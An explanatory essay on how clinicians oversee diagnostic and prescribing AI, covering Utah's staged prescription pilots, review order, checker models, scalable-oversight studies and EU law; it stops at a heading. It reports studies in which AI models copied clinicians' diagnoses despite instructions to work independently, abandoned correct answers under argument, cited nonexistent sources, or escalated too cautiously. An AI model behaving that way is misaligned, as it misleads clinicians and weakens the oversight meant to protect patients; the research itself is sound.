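Utah is testing policies that reduce human review in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that is testing a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions from a fixed list of drugs. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the number of patients at each stage. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the terms for a second company, Legion. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the terms for Nolla Health, whose AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

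| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Final stage | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | Random samples | Performance benchmarks in its proposal |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random samples | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
| Nolla, acne | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

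The pilots also defer individual cases to physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic's AI must pass a request to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Legion's AI must do the same if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These rules use a list of dangers drawn up beforehand and don't require an estimate of whether the AI or the physician is more likely to be right.

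Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians also objected to later stages without a physician's prior approval, and argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medications without human review.

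Doctronic's first five months show how much an agreement rate depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. That rate would fail both Legion's and Nolla's tests. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. That rate would pass Nolla's test but not Legion's. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

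An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious. Those escalations probably took up a little of a physician's time, whereas one wrongly renewed drug could put a patient in hospital. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* is more useful here because it reports how risky the disagreements were. After about three months, none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

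### Evidence for each step

If physicians review the AI's prescriptions later instead of approving them first, some patients will take a wrong drug until a physician notices. That is acceptable if mistakes do little damage in the meantime. A week of unsuitable acne cream is usually harmless, but a week on a drug that interacts badly with another may not be. The evidence for moving to later review should include how serious the AI's errors were and how quickly they could have caused harm. In at least a sample of cases, physicians should also record their decisions before they see the AI's, because otherwise a high agreement rate may partly reflect automation bias. A natural benchmark for that rate is how often two physicians agree. In most of the Doctronic cases where one physician wanted more information, the second disagreed, so it is unrealistic to expect an AI to agree with every physician.

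The early stages include too few patients to measure rare harms well. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 patients in a row without a serious event, and would have to follow them long enough to detect one.

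The move to sampling is a bigger change, because a physician who reviews one case in ten can't correct the other nine. The state should therefore want evidence that the AI's uncorrected error rate is acceptable, for instance that it is no higher than the rate among physicians who handle the same requests. Sampling can still show that the AI is getting worse, but only if the samples are large enough. If an AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a harmful error in one out of 500, a 10% sample would contain such an error about once every five months. Nolla's plan to review every side effect should reveal more, if patients report them.

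Accounts differ on how many cases clinicians will review in Doctronic's middle stage. The state's letter requires a clinician to review every prescription soon after it is issued, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. Reviewing every prescription would provide about ten times as many checked decisions before the final stage begins.

Refills and acne suit this approach because cases accumulate quickly. A rare disease would take far too long to supply the first 250.

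### Sending the case to a specialist

A deferral policy can send a case to someone other than the nearest clinician. Sun and colleagues point out that the doctors on duty outside normal hours may not be from the right specialty. With several people to choose from, the rule is to pick whoever has the best chance of being right after subtracting a penalty for the delay and effort of consulting them. Suppose that, for the 50 rare cases above, a specialist centre would be right 80% of the time, but travel and delay carry a penalty of 10 points. The centre then scores 70%, the AI 60% and the local clinician less than 30%, so the case should go to the centre. If delay were dangerous enough to raise the penalty to 25 points, the centre would score 55% and the AI's answer would be the better choice.

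In the DeepRare study, rare-disease physicians were right less often than the AI when both worked from the same written findings. But a specialist who sees the patient can repeat the examination, take a more pointed history and order the test that settles the question. In the Dutch search for antibody disorders, referral led to tests that showed which patients had one. Deferral algorithms usually treat the human as another reader of the same data, so they underestimate the value of referral.

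Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement between clinician and AI to an independent second clinician. A colleague in the same clinic could do this well for a common condition. But if neither doctor has ever seen a case of amyloidosis, the second opinion adds little, even if it is independent, and two doctors who both doubt the diagnosis could wrongly reassure each other.

Specialist centres can't see every patient the AI flags, because there are thousands of rare diseases and most flags for them are false. They should prioritise the patients for whom a specialist's advantage over the AI would prevent the most harm. A cheap local test can shorten the queue first, as the blood test did in the Dutch scheme. The local clinician's job is to notice what the AI wasn't told and arrange the first test, which doesn't require experience of the disease.

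A hospital could also send the specialist the patient's records instead of the patient. That would be cheaper and faster, but the specialist would have much the same information as the AI, which would remove much of the reason for asking.

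## Should clinicians judge the case before they see the AI's answer?

When a case goes to a clinician, the hospital also has to decide when the clinician sees the AI's answer. The clinician can start from the AI's list of diagnoses, or commit to a diagnosis first and then compare it with the AI's. The AI can also write the whole note for the clinician to edit and approve, as g-AMIE does, but then the clinician may never form a separate opinion.

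Judging first is appealing because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Clinicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can't have taken it from the AI, but they can still abandon it. In the heart-sound experiment, the participants who answered first abandoned their answers when the AI failed.

### AI first or clinician first

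Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggestions for next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using references such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise. In both groups, the AI could also show where it and the physician disagreed and critique each diagnosis.

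Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional references alone, 82% after also consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient.

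These scores don't show which order helps physicians check the AI more effectively. The AI scored 12 points higher than the physicians did without it, so anything that moved their answers closer to the AI's would tend to raise their scores. Review matters most when the AI is wrong, but the averages combine those cases with the ones it got right. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. No physicians revised their answers without the AI, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the case a second time.

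Other comparisons give little support for judging first. Huang and colleagues found that physicians who used PULSE throughout a case did about as well as those who made their own diagnosis first, and sometimes better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

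### An AI that repeats the clinician's diagnosis

Clinicians who judge a case first can form an opinion without being influenced by the AI, but their opinion can then influence the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so, and they later checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. When the AI answered second, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases.

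Some overlap is natural, because two good diagnosticians will often think of the same diseases. To estimate how much, the researchers compared physicians' diagnoses with the lists the AI had written for the same cases when it answered first. All three diagnoses matched in only 3%. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but a difference of 14 matches to one is hard to attribute to chance.

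The AI's agreement is much less informative if the AI copies the physician's diagnosis. Suppose a physician's diagnosis is right in 60 of 100 cases, and an independent AI also lists it in 54 of those 60 cases and in 12 of the 40 where the physician is wrong. When the AI lists the physician's diagnosis, that diagnosis has an 82% chance of being right. The AI leaves out the physician's diagnosis in 28 of the 40 wrong cases, which gives the physician a reason to look again.

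Now suppose the AI copies the physician's diagnosis into its list half the time. It agrees in 83 cases instead of 66, but the physician's diagnosis is right in only 69% of them, not much better than the 60% the physician started with. The AI disagrees with 14 of the physician's errors instead of 28, because copying has turned the other 14 into shared errors.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested newer models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each model a simulated clinician's reasoning that left out the true diagnosis. The models then included that diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points across 21 model configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

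The researchers also had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering did so only about 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. A model that rarely changes its answer is a more independent check, but discussing the case with it is less useful.

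Penda's AI Consult, which used GPT-4o in the Kenyan trial, reads the clinician's notes, including the diagnosis. Including the diagnosis may have made it miss errors that it would have caught from the symptoms alone, although checking a record is a different task from listing possible diagnoses.

A hospital can avoid most of this problem at little cost by having its software give the AI the history and test results without the clinician's opinion, store the answer, and reveal it once the clinician has committed to a diagnosis. Neither then influences the other's first answer. If the AI must be given the clinician's reasoning, a warning may help. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident, the three models they tested regained their lost accuracy.

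Complete separation is harder with real records, because the notes and the choice of tests already reflect what the staff suspected. But the algorithm that flagged Busch's amyloidosis read only the ECG tracing, so his team's suspicion of heart failure couldn't have affected its result.

### Approving a finished draft

The g-AMIE study tested review of a finished draft. Patient actors played each of the 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians followed the same rules as g-AMIE and drafted the same documents. More experienced physicians, who did not know whether a person or the AI had done the interview, edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message to the patient. Independent physicians then rated the notes before and after editing.

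Vedadi and colleagues also used an automated rater to score the leading diagnoses.

| Author of the draft | Leading diagnosis correct | Scenarios in which editing improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 20.0% |

Editing helped least where the drafts were best. It improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. This would be expected if changes to a good draft are more likely to make it worse, but Vedadi and colleagues note that it could also be regression towards the mean, in which unusually good or poor ratings tend to be closer to average the second time.

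The physicians made many edits for reasons other than correcting the diagnosis. They often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its list of diagnoses. They were good at removing details it had made up, and their changes improved its plans for follow-up but tended to make its choice of tests worse. They had no special training for the task and couldn't question the patient themselves. The physicians and the raters may also have disagreed about what a good note should contain.

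Even so, the independent physicians judged that the reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. The study doesn't show whether forming an opinion first would have helped, because no group of reviewers had to diagnose the case from the transcript before opening the draft.

### Reminders about responsibility

When the clinician answers first, software can detect when the AI disagrees and respond. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) describes an online trial that used this approach with 96 physicians and ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Every physician gave a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise the diagnosis if the two differed.

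The groups differed only in the software's instructions about who was responsible, the physician or the AI's developers. The instructions gave one group full responsibility and had another share it equally with the developers. A "dynamic responsibility" group received a reminder about responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, and a control group received no such instructions.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
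|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that liability alone produces careful review. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians much less well calibrated. It also lowered their accuracy, though that drop could be due to chance. The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group.

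That is a large effect for a short message, and the study needs repeating because each group had only 24 physicians. It is also puzzling that the equal-responsibility and reminder groups finished 22 points apart in accuracy, since they began with similar accuracy and revised their answers about equally often.

Liu and Wu don't report how often the AI was right, so the reminder may have made physicians better at rejecting the AI's errors or more willing to accept its correct answers. If GPT-5.2 was as accurate on these cases as the older GPT-5 was on multiple-choice medical questions (91%), most of the gain must have come from accepting correct answers. Liu and Wu also warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminder over time. In a clinic where the AI often suggests diseases that the clinician has never seen, disagreements would be frequent and the reminder might soon become routine.

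### Do teams beat their better member?

Everett's physicians scored close to the AI but not above it, and most research on human and AI teams has found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. Teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

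The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because picking the higher of two scores afterwards favours whichever side was lucky. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. But the same researchers found a similar shortfall in 2024, in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI.

Whether a human-AI team falls short of its better member depends on which member is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, teams beat the better member by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better.

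The medical evidence is thinner but fits this pattern. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, help from a language model raised accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (Feuerriegel, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*). The meta-analysis compared physicians with and without help, so it doesn't show whether assisted physicians did better than the model alone. In a test reported in *RareLens* (2026), physicians improved substantially with help from a rare-disease model but remained less accurate than the model alone.

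Teams can do better on tasks where the AI has no clear lead. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of each explanation. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were four or higher for AI drafts revised by a physician, versus 64.6% for physicians alone and 53.3% for the AI alone. Physicians were at least as good as the AI at this task. An explanation can also improve in many small ways, whereas changing a correct diagnosis usually makes it wrong.

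Changing who answers first is therefore unlikely to make a generalist working with a much stronger AI outperform the AI alone. Dividing the work may be more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they did not establish that dividing the work caused the better results. In diagnosis, the clinician could examine the patient and take the history while the AI proposed diseases that might explain the findings.

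### The cost of an independent first judgement

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI answered first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, answering first would add 19 to 31 minutes.

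Judging the case first could take clinicians longer than approving a draft. Physicians reviewing g-AMIE's work spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. A reviewer who had to read the transcript and reach a diagnosis before opening the draft would save less time.

Judging first is worth an extra minute or two if it prevents serious errors. In Lijo's example, where each missed error loses 600 minutes, one more minute per case would save as much time as it took if it prevented one additional error in every 600 cases. But neither Everett's trial nor the heart-sound experiment gives good evidence that judging first prevents any errors. Until there is better evidence, hospitals have more reason to hide the clinician's opinion from the AI, which takes none of the clinician's time, than to require every clinician to answer first.

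If a hospital does ask for a first judgement, the time is best spent on cases where the clinician has a fair chance of being right when the AI is wrong. A clinician who is unfamiliar with a disease will probably write down a more common one, much as Ames's team first suspected heart failure. Disagreement with the AI can still be useful then, because it gives the clinician a reason to order a test.

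## How can a reviewer check a diagnosis they could not have reached?

A clinician can order the right test for a diagnosis they would never have thought of, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, multiplying 97 by 103 is much easier than finding those two factors of 9,991. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, which are better at verifying facts than at producing them, and compares it to how picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. But recognition is little help with a disease the clinician has never encountered, so the reviewer then needs a check that doesn't depend on it.

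A reviewer can use a confirmatory test to check a diagnosis they could not have reached. Experts reanalysed unsolved cases with an OpenAI model, including that of a patient with early psychosis. According to CLP Magazine's *AI reasoning model boosts rare disease diagnosis yield*, the model connected low-quality readings from chromosome 22 with the patient's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. It suggested that a small piece of the chromosome was missing, a change associated with DiGeorge syndrome, and genome sequencing later confirmed the deletion. Making the connection took broad knowledge of genetics, but a reviewer only had to know that sequencing could show whether the piece was missing.

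Sequencing works best as a check when someone has already named the variant to look for. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* notes that a sequencing report can list hundreds of candidate variants, and that working out which ones matter means comparing the patient's features with thousands of diseases. A clinician who receives such a list has to find a diagnosis rather than check one. DeepRare has the same difficulty. Adding genetic data in the 168 cases that had it raised the system's share of correct first answers from 39.9% to 69.1%. It still ranked the wrong disease first in nearly a third of these cases, although genetic testing had confirmed the diagnosis in all of them.

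### What the reviewer can check against

AI recommendations differ in what a reviewer can check them against before acting.

| Best available check | Example | What the reviewer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive test | Sequencing for a suspected deletion | To know which test would settle the question, and to have access to it | It may be slow, expensive or risky |
| Cited evidence | Case reports that DeepRare links to its diagnosis | Time to read the sources and compare them with the patient | Genuine sources can accompany a wrong diagnosis |
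| The patient's later course | Whether a new acne cream works | Follow-up, and a plan for what would count against the diagnosis | Many patients recover anyway, and others may come to harm first |
| Nothing before the decision | Whether a patient with chest pain can go home tonight | Experience, or a colleague who has it | An inexperienced reviewer adds little |

The available check depends on the clinic as well as the disease. Busch's amyloidosis belongs in the top row only because Mayo could do the imaging.

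Many rare diseases have a decisive test. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* notes that symptoms alone can't confirm a rare disease and that most require genetic or laboratory confirmation. So a reviewer who doesn't know the disease should first use a source other than the AI's answer to find out which result would confirm or refute the diagnosis. Whether to order the test then depends on its cost and on the harm of missing the disease.

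### Why good references don't make a diagnosis right

When no test is available, the reviewer can read the AI's reasons and the sources it cites. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports that specialists agreed with DeepRare's reasoning chains 95.4% of the time. Ten specialists rated the references in 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists on each case. They saw the patient's information, the system's diagnosis and its references, and they counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* describes the 95.4% as a reference-accuracy score, which doesn't measure how often the diagnosis was right.

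If DeepRare mistakes one disease for another and cites three genuine papers about the wrong one, all three can pass this test. If the 180 cases were like those in its main tests, DeepRare's first answer was wrong in about 77 of them. Even if every rejected reference came from those 77 cases, about 89% of their references would still have passed. A reviewer can therefore treat a bad reference as a useful warning, but can infer very little from good references about whether the diagnosis is right.

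The specialists did reject some references because a wrong diagnosis had led the system to irrelevant sources. Other rejected references were web addresses that didn't exist, which any reviewer could discover by clicking on them.

Checking DeepRare's facts and sources would not catch most of its failures. Specialists examined 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from the system's top five diagnoses.

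| Main failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 |
| Chose a disease that closely resembles the right one | 77 |
| Chose a related disease | 31 |
| Got a fact wrong in its reasoning | 5 |
| Misused the evidence it had found | 5 |

A reviewer who verified every fact and citation might have caught the last ten cases, or 5%. In one kind of weighing error, the system gave too much weight to a positive antibody test, which occurs in many conditions, and too little to a very low enzyme level, which was far more informative. Both results were real, so noticing the mistake requires knowing how much each should count, which clinicians learn from seeing patients with the disease.

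An inexperienced reviewer has more hope with the 77 lookalikes. For example, DeepRare often confused a disorder of the CTCF gene with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which looks similar. The two have different genetic causes, so a genetic test can tell them apart when a description of the symptoms can't.

### Right diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

Confirming the diagnosis doesn't show that the rest of the AI's advice was safe. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases to seven AI systems, though only four worked on every set of cases. The cases were 96 heart patients at a Chinese hospital, 96 at an American one, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each step, the AI was given only the results available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. People with clinical training rated a sample of these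 decisions, and senior physicians settled the raters' larger disagreements.

A reviewer who looks only at the final diagnosis can miss earlier decisions that could have harmed the patient. Among the Chinese hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 76.2% for the American patients and 39.6% for the teaching cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked only on the Chinese cases, reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6% of the time, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

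Nobody acted on the advice, so these are judgements about potential harm. They are also uncertain, since ten raters who assessed the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the harm would have been at least moderate. Chen and colleagues also warn against using such figures to dismiss these systems altogether, because in some settings the systems might still be safer than current practice.

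The researchers then tested what happens when an overseer intervenes. They took 150 cases up to the AI's first error and continued each one in four ways. In one, the AI received no feedback. In another, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In the other two, it received a full correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reasons for that action, one in a structured format and the other in ordinary prose.

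| Result | "Reconsider" only | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone, and the next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6% of errors, so the content of the correction mattered rather than its format. A reviewer who doesn't know the disease can tell the AI to think again, but to write the full correction they would need to consult a guideline or a specialist.

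Full corrections also led to more new problems, although the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percentage points. Few of the corrections were themselves faulty. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI kept following corrections after new results had made them out of date. A reviewer who corrects a plan should therefore check it again when new results arrive.

### A second AI as the checker

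A hospital could have another AI check the diagnosis, since it would have the broad knowledge that the clinician lacks, but its usefulness depends heavily on the kind of error it has to detect. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and asked language models to rate each note against a transcript of the consultation. They then measured how reliably the models rated the flawed note lower, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

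The checkers had trouble with omissions because "Is anything missing?" is an open question, with no wrong sentence to point to. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the AI first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Even so, one version caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The original eight checkers answered without extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic, so checkers that use it might do better.

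Checkers can also raise too many alarms. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in AI answers to medical questions and had a program compare each claim with evidence from a search. In a sample of planted errors that ordinary scoring had missed, the program flagged about 78%, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right, but warnings on more than half of all answers would probably cause alert fatigue. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinical reviewers.

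A more selective checker could point the clinician to the doubtful parts of an answer. *EviGen* (2026) describes one that checks each step of an AI's written reasoning and labels suspect ones with the likely type of error. This works better for false statements than for DeepRare's weighing errors, in which every step can be sound and the conclusion still wrong.

A second AI may make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a different provider may not solve the problem, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as similar as those of judges from the same provider. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation between two models' errors was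 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the errors in people's pooled answers.

Agreement among several AI answers can therefore be falsely reassuring. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight AI answers agreed. On three standard tests, 13.4% to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder test 79.0% were. Telling the AI to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against its answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. So a clinician who wants a second AI to test a diagnosis should give it contrary evidence, such as a finding that the diagnosis doesn't explain, although most wrong answers in the study did not change even then.

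### Lessons from scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study the more general problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI that outperforms them, which they call scalable oversight. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time, while raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the raters' majority judgment was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

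The researchers then split raters from the same pool into groups and showed each group different parts of the AI's work on those 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate where the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and the majority judgment of raters shown quoted evidence when it was not, and was right 91.3% of the time.

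As the raters gained practice, they became more accurate on their own and the evidence stopped helping them. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

Other forms of help have done little to expose AI errors. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, three raters' most common answer was right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong, but on only 20.6% when raters saw three suggested answers from that model. The raters weren't randomly assigned, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. When the model's top answer was wrong but a lower-ranked suggestion was right, raters seldom chose the right one, even though they couldn't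 see the ranking.

These tasks resemble diagnosis in that the person knows less than the AI and has limited time. Checking a sentence against the web is similar to checking whether a paper links a symptom to a disease. It is much less like deciding which of several diseases best explains a patient's findings, which is where most of DeepRare's errors occurred. The raters also had nothing at stake, and the researchers often pooled several people's separate answers, whereas a clinic usually has one reviewer. But a clinician can examine the patient and order tests, which none of the raters could do.

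A hospital also can't simply hide the AI's diagnosis and show the evidence. Papers about amyloidosis would reveal the diagnosis, and an inexperienced clinician needs the name of the disease most. The hospital could still show the name with its sources and withhold the AI's confidence and argument, at least until the clinician has looked for findings that don't fit. None of these studies tested this with doctors.

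### Ruling diseases out

Imaging can confirm amyloidosis if the AI suggests it, but if the AI suggests only ordinary heart failure, no single test can confirm that nothing else is wrong. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having one of 50 rare diseases, all equally likely. A negative result from a perfect test for one of them lowers that chance only to 9.8%. Testing for all 50 would be expensive, and if each test gave a false positive in 1% of healthy people, a patient with none of the diseases would have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

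Broad tests are a limited check. According to OpenAI, roughly half of people with suspected rare genetic diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review. A negative result can also go out of date, because researchers identify some 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year. If an AI system doesn't cover a disease, its not listing that disease is even weaker evidence against it than a negative test result.

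The reviewer can make the problem more manageable by replacing "Have we missed anything?" with a list of specific questions, as Fox and colleagues did for clinical notes. Which dangerous and treatable diseases could cause these symptoms, and has anyone tested for each? Which findings does the current diagnosis leave unexplained? An AI is well suited to drafting such a list, and a clinician who couldn't have written it can still see which tests are missing from the record. *VeriDx* (2026) describes an AI checker with one part that reviews the list of possible diagnoses and another that looks for missing examinations. The first part mainly reduced the tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early, and the second mainly improved the choice of tests. Some risk always remains, because nobody has a complete list of what might be wrong with a patient, whereas a transcript contains every fact that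 a note could omit.

A negative result from the ECG algorithm would have left Ames with that risk. If one in ten patients with symptoms like Busch's had amyloidosis, "Not Detected" would have lowered his chance of having it to about 2.5%, or to about 3.6% given the algorithm's lower sensitivity for the hereditary form. Either figure could justify imaging if missing the disease were 50 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up. The algorithm would not have tested for other rare causes of his symptoms.

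## Should a clinician keep the final say, and does the law leave them free to use it?

A clinician who orders imaging after the ECG algorithm has returned "Not Detected" is overriding the AI, just as Ames would have been if he had ignored the score of 98. European and American rules are both based on the assumption that clinicians can make such choices. European law will require developers to make it possible for clinicians to override the AI, while US law exempts some software from regulation on the grounds that a clinician can check it.

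### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output and to disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. Developers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

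The Act therefore protects the option to override but doesn't require anyone to be good at it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The physicians in Qazi's trial had trained in evaluating AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on developers and paying too little attention to how design and context cause the bias. A hospital that allows two minutes per case can undo the effect of the developer's warnings.

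Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places, but does not apply that rule to diagnosis. With some exceptions, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027 (Hogan Lovells, *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to difficulties with technical standards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but any system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers who frequently update their software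 may soon lose the exemption.

The duties could also shrink before they take effect. The July amendments kept medical devices among the products that must meet the Act's requirements directly, while removing machinery. But a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, would make medical device law the main framework. Hogan Lovells expects that proposal to exempt AI devices from most of the Act. Many clinicians also use AI that no device rules cover. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated.

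### The FDA's test of independent review

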